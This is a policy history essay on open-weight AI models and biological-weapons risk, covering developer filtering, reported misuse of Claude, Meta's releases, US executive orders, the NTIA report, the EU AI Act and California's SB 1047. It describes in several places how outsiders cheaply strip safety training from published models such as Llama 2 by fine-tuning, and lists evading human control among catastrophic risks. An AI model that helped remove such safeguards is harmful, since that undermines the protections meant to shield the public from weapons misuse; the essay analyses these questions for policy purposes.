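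Filtering can also hinder legitimate users. David Manheim, founder of a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that developers should consider leaving out the microbiology of infectious diseases altogether. He acknowledged that this would make models less useful for some research but suspected the tradeoff was worthwhile. A vaccine laboratory that relies on open models because its data are confidential would lose some of the help it most needs. It could supply its own papers to the model, but an attacker could do the same.

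Not all open developers have adopted the idea. Reflection removed sexual content and personal data from Beam's training text, but put off filtering for particular harms until later models. Instead, it trained Beam to refuse harmful requests, and reported that Beam refused or redirected 89% of harmful requests of all kinds in the company's own tests. That is a high rate for an open-weight model, but the Llama 2 hackathon had shown that this kind of safeguard is easy to remove.

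### Recorded attempts at misuse

The clearest public record of attempted biological misuse comes from a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on abuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that could make it more harmful (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*, linked a case involving a mosquito-borne virus to a foreign military laboratory.

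The users in these cases were scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The cases fit the concern about skilled attackers that most experts had expressed to Transformer, rather than the scenario that dominated the debate in 2023, in which a model turns a beginner into a bioterrorist. It is unclear how close any of the research came to a weapon. Some scientists alter viruses to prepare for outbreaks, and Anthropic said only that the research could have led to biological weapons.

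The known cases involve Claude, but that is not evidence that people misuse closed models more than open ones. Moonshot could not see the same request if someone typed it into a private copy of its Kimi model. Even for closed models, the record includes only the misuse that a company notices and decides to publish.

Nobody is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with the help of AI, which counts against the most alarming predictions. If open models were already causing an average of one major epidemic a year, the chance of two years without one would be about 14%.

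Two years without a major epidemic are very little evidence about smaller risks, which could still be serious. Righetti estimated the annual chance of a major epidemic at 0.15% without capable, unprotected AI and about 1% with it. The chance of two years without such an epidemic is 99.7% at the lower rate and 98% at the higher, so that outcome is almost equally likely under either. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally plausible would need about 80 years without a major epidemic before considering the lower rate twice as likely as the higher.

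Smaller attacks and failed attempts would provide evidence sooner, but they are rare and often hard to detect. A person who consulted an open model and then gave up in the laboratory might leave no trace. Steph Batalis, a researcher at CSET, told Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. She said that with so few cases, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else stops people. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare, which suggests that few people with the necessary skills want to carry one out. A model that gave those skills to many more people would increase the risk only if some of them wanted to do so.

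### Meta's later releases

Meta, whose Llama models started the dispute, has since wavered over whether to release its best models openly. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model. *Life After Llama* described this as a turn away from the company's open strategy and reported concern among developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

Meta partly reversed course in August. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta would focus on open-weight models again. Meta published a small one, Muse Glimmer, and promised the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. But when it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish its weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

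On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a model for programming and carrying out tasks on a user's behalf that can run on powerful desktop computers. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) notes that, by Meta's own account, it was less capable than Muse Wonder, which the company had released that Monday. Meta therefore still publishes the weights of very capable models, but no longer those of its best model.

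Zuckerberg gave his reasons in an essay of more than 6,000 words in August. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes his view that prosperity comes from "individual empowerment" and that a "balance of power" is the foundation of safety. The safety argument had become more prominent since 2023, when he defended open source to reporters mainly on economic grounds. It is most convincing where people can use AI to defend themselves against other people's AI, as in computer security, or where the danger is that one company or government becomes too powerful. It is less convincing for a contagious disease, because knowing that everyone else has an equally good model may not deter someone willing to start an epidemic, and Amodei's objection that vaccines are slow still applies.

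## Federal and European rules on open weights

Meta could publish Muse Spark Open in October 2026 because neither the United States government nor the European Union had banned developers from publishing the weights of capable models. Officials in both places included in their legal texts the argument that such models would help people make biological weapons, but they disagreed about what to do while the evidence was incomplete. In Washington, competition with China later became the main reason to support open models.

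### The executive order of 2023

President Biden signed his executive order on AI three months after Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified to the Senate. Most of its safety rules applied to what it called dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of weights and a wide range of uses, that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its first example is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The others are powerful cyberattacks and evading human control.

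To account for fine-tuning, the definition also covers a model that someone could easily modify to perform such tasks, even if it has built-in safeguards. Seger and colleagues had proposed a similar standard a month earlier, and on this point the drafters adopted the view of those who wanted restrictions. In a 2023 commentary for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre called all three dangers in the definition "somewhat speculative", though he thought early signs in the best models suggested that later ones could have these abilities.

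Companies developing such models had to tell the government their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected them, and how the models performed in red teaming. Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies also had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. This requirement did not mention chemical or nuclear weapons, which suggests how much the summer's testimony about biology had influenced the drafters. The order did not forbid publishing weights.

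The order's reporting rules also applied to very few models. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, they covered general models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word piece. For the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion weights and 1.4 trillion word pieces, that comes to about 5.5 × 10²³, less than a hundredth of the threshold. The order therefore targeted future models, as Amodei and Seger and colleagues had recommended, not the ones that had started the dispute.

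For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. Researchers use these models to study and design biological molecules. The order doesn't explain the lower figure, but most of these models are much smaller than chatbots, so a threshold set for chatbots would have missed nearly all of them. Since the release of Llama 2, people had been arguing about whether a chatbot might help a beginner understand what specialists already know. The lower threshold addressed a different biological risk, that a design model might help a specialist make something new.

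The order also addressed the physical stages of an attack. It directed the White House science office to draw up a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, and it required agencies that fund life sciences research to make their grantees buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Many defenders of open models preferred this kind of safeguard.

Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on open weights and report back with advice. It cited "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" from publishing weights, such as the removal of safeguards.

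### What commenters said about biology

The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency responsible for the consultation, published its request for comment in February 2024 and received 332 responses. Many commenters wanted it to judge open models by their marginal risk. They included Meta, Microsoft and GitHub, but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of the organisations most worried about pandemics.

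*Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which the center, a leading biosecurity organisation, submitted six months after the hackathon, conceded much of the sceptics' case about existing models. It accepted that current language models did not substantially help people plan biological attacks, and that a good plan is quite different from the ability to carry it out. In a footnote, it made the same criticism as 1a3orn, that Gopal and colleagues had not compared their altered Llama 2 with the internet alone.

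But the center thought present models were a poor guide to those of the next few years. It noted that experts with GPT-4 had scored higher than the control group on all five of OpenAI's measures of accuracy, though the differences were not statistically significant. It also noted that nobody had tested models deliberately trained on virology, or language models used with biological design models. And it expected laboratory skill to become less of an obstacle, because researchers can increasingly pay for remote access to automated equipment. These are good reasons to keep testing, but they don't show how soon a model would help a novice.

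One of the center's examples was Evo, an open model trained on genetic sequences. For safety, its developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. Within a month of the release, someone fine-tuned Evo on data about the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect people. This showed that others can quickly extend a published model into an area its developers avoided, if they have the data. The viruses in this case are not known to cause disease, and gene therapists use them to deliver treatments, so the fine-tuning did little to help anyone make a weapon.

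The center asked for rules limited to the worst outcomes, in which a model makes it substantially easier to recreate a dangerous virus or create a new one that could start a pandemic. It suggested that the government consider narrow export controls on such models in the future. Even a narrow export control on weights would amount to a ban on publishing the models it covered.

Other commenters took firmer positions. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) opposed any restriction on open models. It compared such restrictions to earlier attempts to control encryption, and expected them to do little about the risks and to make American companies less competitive. GitHub argued that the government should compare open models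 with books and internet searches as well as with closed models, and that the available evidence did not justify restrictions.

OpenAI gave an example of what a developer loses by publishing weights. It had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had run the models on their own machines. This is an advantage of closed models, but the example came from computer security. A company might find it harder to recognise a biological attacker, whose questions could look like any student's.

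### Why the NTIA chose monitoring

In July 2024, NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which applied a stricter version of marginal risk than most commenters had proposed. A risk counted only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines. To justify restricting weights, the risk also had to come from future models and exceed the risk from models people could already download, because no rule could recall those.

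The last condition is sensible for a regulator, but one could object that many small increases can add up. The NTIA partly anticipated this objection, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that the government should manage the risks of both open and closed models. It did not explain how to count the combined effect of many releases.

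The NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with biological weapons than information already on the internet. This was too definite, because the RAND and OpenAI trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the NTIA itself wrote elsewhere in the same chapter that the difference between open models and other sources "remains unclear". It also noted that information may not be the highest barrier to making such weapons. But it warned that future models might pose a risk if they reasoned better or if their developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected data about weapons.

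The NTIA concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance and act, possibly by restricting access to weights, if the risks substantially outweighed the benefits. The agency's fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) was more enthusiastic than the report, presenting the recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available.

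Uncertainty could justify waiting before release as easily as it could justify monitoring. The NTIA preferred monitoring because it thought a ban would have its own drawbacks. Outside researchers would lose access to the models they needed to study, investment might move abroad, and developers in other countries could publish similar models anyway. A ban might also violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Monitoring would give the government time to hire specialists it badly needed, because by the NTIA's own account the government could not yet track or respond to many of the risks.

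The plan depended on what the agency called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Officials would test the best closed models, learn what open ones would soon be able to do and intervene before anyone published the weights. Because nobody can recall a model after its weights are published, this was a good plan as long as the runway was long enough. Among commenters, the Center for AI Policy estimated the lag at about a year and a half, while the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Epoch AI later found that it had fallen to three or four months, which gives a government very little time to test a model, consult lawyers and impose a restriction.

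An appendix gives an example of how officials might decide, based on how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials were to get. If an average adult could make one with the model, but only heavily regulated suppliers sold the materials, the appendix suggests restricting models. If the materials were just as tightly controlled but the person needed a specialised doctorate, the government would do nothing. In cases between these two, officials could often control the materials instead.

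The NTIA meant this only as an illustration, but it shows what evidence could have changed the policy. It also differs from the marginal-risk test in the rest of the report. The experts would consider how much help the model added, but the decision would depend on the overall danger. Several models that each added a little help could therefore still lead to a restriction, which answers some of the criticism of marginal risk.

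The agency also noticed that the order's definition was becoming outdated. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 was too small to qualify, but it beat the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on several tests. Evo, with 7 billion weights, was also too small. The NTIA thought the government should consider biological design models of any size if they were capable enough. In December 2024, a few weeks before the administration left office, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) asked the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, for guidelines on sharing the weights of biological models with worrying abilities.

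### The European Union's exemption and its limit

European legislators also had to decide whether to treat open models differently, but they were writing a binding law. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on the developers of all foundation models, including models released under open-source licences. That November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that argued for codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models.

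France had a particular interest in the outcome because Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, was publishing weights and hoped to compete with the American companies. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and campaigned against strict rules for foundation models. After negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France accepted the text only in February 2024. It had objected because of industrial competition, mainly with the United States, and its objection did not depend on whether language models could help make weapons. Later that month Mistral launched its most capable model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft, so the interests of European companies did not always match those of open source.

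France got part of what it wanted. Article 53 of the AI Act exempts developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators, or for companies that build on their model, if they publish the model's weights, architecture and information about its use under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The licence has to let people use, modify and distribute the model, so Meta's Llama licences, which forbid some uses, probably do not qualify. A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, meaning finished applications rather than models. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that this exemption does not cover prohibited or high-risk uses, or those with special transparency rules.

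The exemption from documentation does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. By default, these are models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a tenth of the American threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the company's own figures, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights. *Recital 104*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that being transparent and open-source is not a sufficient reason to exempt them from these duties.

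Biological weapons are one of several reasons for this limit. *Recital 110* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, discrimination and disinformation. It also states that the level of risk is affected by the developer's release strategy and by whether safeguards can be removed. The European Commission's later explanation of the law, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons as its first example of a systemic risk.

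The legislators also accepted the point about recall. According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, regulators especially need early notice of models that developers plan to release as open source, because the law may be harder to enforce after release. Seger and colleagues had made the same argument for caution, but the European Union used it to justify notice and assessment and did not ban publication.

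A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. Bengio was among the chairs who drafted its safety chapter. CSET explains that companies following the code must always assess four risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even if they consider biology irrelevant to their model.

Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. If they find a risk unacceptable, they have to add safeguards and assess it again. For an open model, those safeguards would have to keep working after other people modified it, so a developer that took the code seriously might have to keep a very capable model closed. However, the requirement is less strict than it sounds because companies write and justify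 their own criteria for acceptable risk. They also agree to monitor models after release, which is much harder when people run private copies.

The European code differs most from the NTIA's report in how it treats missing evidence. It invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and asks companies to consider where model development is heading. The NTIA faced much the same uncertainty but left developers free to publish until the government found a reason to intervene, whereas the code requires developers to investigate first. The code also encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical abilities.

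Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements, since signing the code is only one way to do so. The Act's consolidated text of July 2026 keeps the exemption for open models and the exception to it for models with systemic risk. The exemption mainly reflects a wish to help European developers compete. The exception reflects concern about several severe risks, with biological risk prominent among them.

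### American policy after January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. This ended the reporting rules and the federal definition that mentioned biological weapons, and left states such as California to consider binding rules of their own. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that alarmed many people in Washington. Neither Chinese open models nor arguments about biological weapons drove the revocation, which the Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform because, it said, the order hindered innovation.

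Competition with China was much more important in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, which treated the spread of American open weights as an advantage over its rival. The plan argued that open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research, and that America needed leading open models "founded on American values". Developers would decide whether to publish weights, while the government would help start-ups and academics get computing power and encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. The Biden administration had also supported openness, and CNAS had told the NTIA in 2024 that leading Chinese laboratories were training their own models with the methods Meta had used for Llama. But the NTIA had mainly considered whether the risks justified restricting open weights.

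The same plan warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. It proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and called for suppliers to share information so that a customer refused by one could not simply go to another. It also directed CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, including biological ones. The White House therefore relied mainly on DNA suppliers to prevent misuse, as Bommasani and colleagues had recommended in 2023. This approach fits well with support for open weights, although its success depends on how thoroughly suppliers screen and whether attackers can find one that does not screen.

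In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies can voluntarily give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not create a licensing requirement. It covers models identified through classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

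A model that was very good at virology could therefore fall outside the framework if it were unremarkable at hacking. The federal government had moved its attention to cyberattacks even though the evidence on biology had become stronger. When Biden's order put biological weapons first, the evidence consisted mainly of expert judgement and exercises without control groups. By the time Trump signed his, several trials had found that models helped people with written biological work, and Anthropic was about to warn of a substantial risk from its newest models. Concern about foreign adversaries also influenced Trump's order, which includes measures to protect American intellectual property, but cybersecurity determined which models the review would cover.

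A review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because it may be the last chance to prevent harm. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The administration could not have suspended access to published weights. But the framework is voluntary, and a foreign company has little reason to wait for American officials. CAISI could test Kimi K3 in July, but Moonshot was free to publish it whatever the result.

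## California's SB 1047

California's legislature came closest to voting on the arguments of 2023. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline for a bill on advanced AI in September 2023, the same month that Harris and Zuckerberg argued about anthrax. He introduced it as Senate Bill 1047 the following February. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

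Many of the same people took sides on SB 1047. Fortune (2024) listed a16z, LeCun and Ng among the critics, along with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for computer vision research. The supporters included Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. The dispute over funding also resumed. One of the bill's three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, dismissed a list of supporters linked to effective altruism as "EA just doing EA things".

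### Which models and which harms

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Wiener took the operations threshold from Biden's executive order, so the bill, like the order, was about future models. The bill lacked the order's lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, so it would not have covered a small design model such as Evo.

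SB 1047 was meant to prevent what it called "critical harm". The first kind was mass casualties from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The last kind was any other harm of comparable severity.

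Legislators repeatedly rewrote the part of this definition that set what a model should be compared with. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, a capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model, which was a test of marginal risk. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected in its own *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the test might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the maker could just as easily have picked up a knife. The committee replaced the test with an exemption for harm caused by information that was already public. It admitted that this was also imperfect, because information found online might have come from another advanced model.

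The August amendments dealt with that problem. Information now counted as public only if an ordinary person could reasonably get it from somewhere other than a covered model. This kept developers from excusing their own releases by pointing to a rival's, a practice that lets small marginal risks add up. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, gives the example of a model that does an expert's work of combining obscure virology papers into a usable plan for a weapon. The plan would not be exempt merely because the papers were public.

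The exemption resembles 1a3orn's substitution principle, but its "ordinary person" test largely favours Gopal and colleagues' position on convenience. Zuckerberg's reply to Harris, that the instructions were already online, would have been a legal defence only if a person without special skills could have found them.

### The duties and the penalties

SB 1047 required that, before training a covered model, a developer protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety plan describing how it would test for critical harms. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess it and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of them remained. The bill required an independent audit of compliance every year from 2026.

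The bill required the developer to publish its safety plan and the auditor's report, though it could black out passages to protect public safety or trade secrets. The state attorney general could ask to see the full versions. Outsiders had to take Anthropic's early biology research on trust, and the bill would have partly solved that problem because at least one public official could have read the details.

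Only the attorney general could sue under the bill. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages. The standard was much less strict than the one Gopal and colleagues had proposed, which would have made developers pay for a catastrophe regardless of fault. Under SB 1047, a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have broken the law even if a catastrophe followed.

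### When someone else modifies a released model

The hardest problem was deciding what to require of a developer whose model other people can change. Suppose a company spends $200 million training a model and publishes the weights, and a stranger then removes the safeguards for $200, as outside developers had done with Llama 2. The bill's final text would not have required the company to shut down the stranger's copy or report what the stranger did with it.

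The company would, however, have had to consider how other people might modify the model before publishing it. Its safety plan had to explain how its tests assessed later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. If a cheap modification would predictably enable the model to give competent help with making a pandemic virus, the company could hardly argue that the risk of publishing it was reasonable.

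The bill applied the same standard to open and closed developers, but for a dangerous model only a closed developer had much chance of meeting it, because it could point to its filters, monitoring and power to suspend accounts. An open developer had to show that its model was safe enough without these safeguards. Methods that might have helped open developers, such as OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss and the filtering of training data in *Deep Ignorance*, appeared only in 2025.

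Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned the published model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become responsible for it as a developer. Otherwise, only the original developer would have had duties, so a start-up that spent $1 million adapting the model for hospitals would have had none.

The Assembly committee doubted that this could work. A fine-tuner could use almost 30% of the computing needed to train a model at the threshold, and the original developer would still have to answer for the result. Yet fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour with far less computing than that. The committee compared a leaked figure for GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion word pieces, with OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 word pieces, are enough to start changing a model, which is about one part in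 65 million. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a range. Its remedy was to let regulators adjust the thresholds from 2027, which would not have helped much, because no threshold separates harmless fine-tuning from harmful fine-tuning that costs $200.

The final text also seems to contain a mistake on this point. A fine-tuned copy was a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition excluded the cheap modifications that worried people most. This was probably an accident of the August amendments, since the June version had no such condition and the final text still required the safety plan to cover fine-tuning of any size. A court might well have held the developer responsible anyway, on the ground that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

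In a joint letter to Wiener, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to type a ransom note. The comparison works well for ordinary crime but less well for a harm that the criminal could not have caused without the product, and the bill excluded harms to which the model had made no material contribution. The blogger thezvi took the opposite view in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, arguing that if any change to a model ended the original developer's responsibility, open developers would never be responsible for anything, because anyone can easily undo their precautions.

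Opponents of the bill were right that developers cannot foresee everything strangers will do with a model, but by 2024 developers could foresee that some would remove its safeguards. The two sides mainly disagreed over whether a developer that could not prevent this should be free to publish a dangerous model.

### What the amendments changed

Wiener narrowed the rules on derivative models and shutdown repeatedly. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* gives the dates of the versions.

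| Version, 2024 | Models modified by others | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | No limit on how far someone could change a model before the original developer's responsibility ended | All copies and derivatives |
| 5 June | Responsibility ends if someone fine-tunes with more than 25% of the original computing | Only machines under the control of the developer or a computing provider; copies under a standard public licence exempt |
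| 20 June | A fixed limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations replaces the 25% rule | Covered models, and those derivatives that the developer controls |
| Late August (final) | Fine-tuners have no duties unless they also spend more than $10 million | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls |

The shutdown rule had caused the most alarm. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that advocates of open models feared only a closed model could comply. The wording of the March version supported this fear, because developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener said he had never intended this. The changes of 5 June largely addressed the complaint and also removed the requirement for developers to report incidents involving copies outside their control.

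The later wording was less clear. On 2 August, a16z (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024) pointed out to Wiener that the phrase about the developer's control applied to derivatives but not to covered models themselves. Wiener's reading was still plausible, because the bill classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative. The final text removed the ambiguity by adding the same phrase to covered models.

thezvi, who supported the bill, thought these concessions defeated its purpose. An emergency shutdown matters most for a model that has turned out to be dangerous, and the law now exempted the models that nobody could shut down. That is true, but no wording could have made published weights recallable. The alternatives were to exempt them or to ban them.

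The limits on fine-tuning addressed a different concern, that the developer of an open model would be liable for a much larger system that others built on it. The $10 million minimum, which no agency could change, reassured small companies that adapted open models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had complained that "reasonable assurance" of safety was too open-ended, and the August amendments replaced it with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. The three organisations had also called the bill's definition of open source too narrow, and the final text contained no definition of the term.

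The amendments did not resolve the complaint that open developers had to consider, before release, what other people might do with their models. Wiener could not have dropped this requirement without exempting open weights almost entirely. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued as the bill went to Newsom, still warned of serious harm to the open-source ecosystem.

### The opponents' reasons

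At least nine letters and statements against the bill objected to its effect on open models. They came from Mozilla, a16z, Meta, Y Combinator, the state and national chambers of commerce, a member of Congress, the AI Alliance and the organisers of a veto petition. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The AI Alliance, a group of open developers that Meta and IBM founded in 2023, said the bill would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make them depend more on proprietary ones. The petition, *Open Letter*, put the threat to open-source development ahead of the threat to investment.

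The evidence on biology came up far less often. By the second week of August, Wiener had received three detailed letters, from a16z, from Mozilla and its partners, and from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee. Only Lofgren questioned whether advanced models could cause mass casualties. Mozilla and its partners did not discuss the subject, and a16z mentioned biological weapons once, to note that making them was already a crime.

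That last argument doesn't address the bill's purpose. The law against biological weapons punishes the attacker, who may be dead or impossible to find, whereas SB 1047 would have required precautions from the company whose model the attacker used.

a16z listed seven objections, with the treatment of open models last. Some of the others were mistaken. The firm counted three existing models above the bill's fine-tuning threshold, but it was counting the computing used to train them from scratch, whereas the threshold applied only to further training of a covered model, and there were no covered models yet. It also said that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. The version of 20 June already limited the duties to developers, and a person became one only by training a covered model or fine-tuning one on a very large scale.

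Lofgren's letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), came closest to repeating the debate of 2023. Citing Kapoor and colleagues, she wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties or help create harmful weapons. She also cited the NTIA's advice, published the week before, that the government should monitor open models but not restrict them yet. Unlike many opponents, she acknowledged that the dangers of some open models might justify the bill's precautions, but wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

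Lofgren's sources supported her less firmly than she implied. Kapoor and colleagues had called the research insufficient, but they had not called the risk low. The NTIA's plan depended on somebody testing the most capable models early, and SB 1047 would have required their developers to do this. Her claim that standard tests for critical harms did not yet exist was stronger. She and other members of Congress raised the point again in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, in which the House Science Committee Democrats called AI safety an unsolved technical problem.

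OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set the rules, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of Wiener's reply. Its opposition had little to do with open weights or biology. In that reply, Wiener said the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill.

### The supporters' replies

Hinton and Bengio had endorsed the bill by April, before most of the amendments. Hinton called it "a very sensible approach" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". Bengio described it as a major step towards what he had recommended to legislators. The bill was milder than his proposal to the US Senate to license access to model weights. Neither mentioned open weights or biological weapons in the statements that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted.

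In a letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), Wiener denied that the bill would ban open releases in practice. He cited the shutdown amendment and a seat for the open-source community on the board that would oversee the law. He was right that the bill contained no ban, but he did not explain how the developer of an open model could satisfy the duty to prevent harm from modified copies.

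Wiener turned to biology when he answered Lofgren on 11 August. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), he called the risks "well-documented". He cited an expert who had tested a model and found it much better than a year earlier, Esvelt's prediction that models would soon be able to create new pathogens, Amodei's 2023 testimony and OpenAI's report on GPT-4. He did not cite the trials that RAND and OpenAI had published in January.

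Wiener and Lofgren argued over whether the danger was already documented, much as people had argued over Llama 2 the year before. The trials would not have helped Wiener much, but they had tested existing models, and the bill was about larger ones. He could have said plainly that the bill was based on a forecast about those larger models.

Anthropic had done more than any other company to raise the risk of biological weapons with the Senate, and Wiener had cited its warnings. But it did not initially support SB 1047, the first major AI bill to address that risk. It asked for changes, and Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* quotes Wiener as saying that the August amendments met Anthropic's core concerns. Amodei then told Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain.

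### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He did not mention open source, open weights or biological weapons.

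The point about size is valid for biological design models, but it is a reason to cover more models, not fewer. Wiener had made the bill more vulnerable to this objection. The March version would have covered any model that performed as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, however little computing it used. In June he dropped that clause and added the $100 million minimum, mainly to reassure start-ups. Industry had already raised the governor's leading objection in April, when the California Chamber of Commerce complained that small models could be riskier than large ones.

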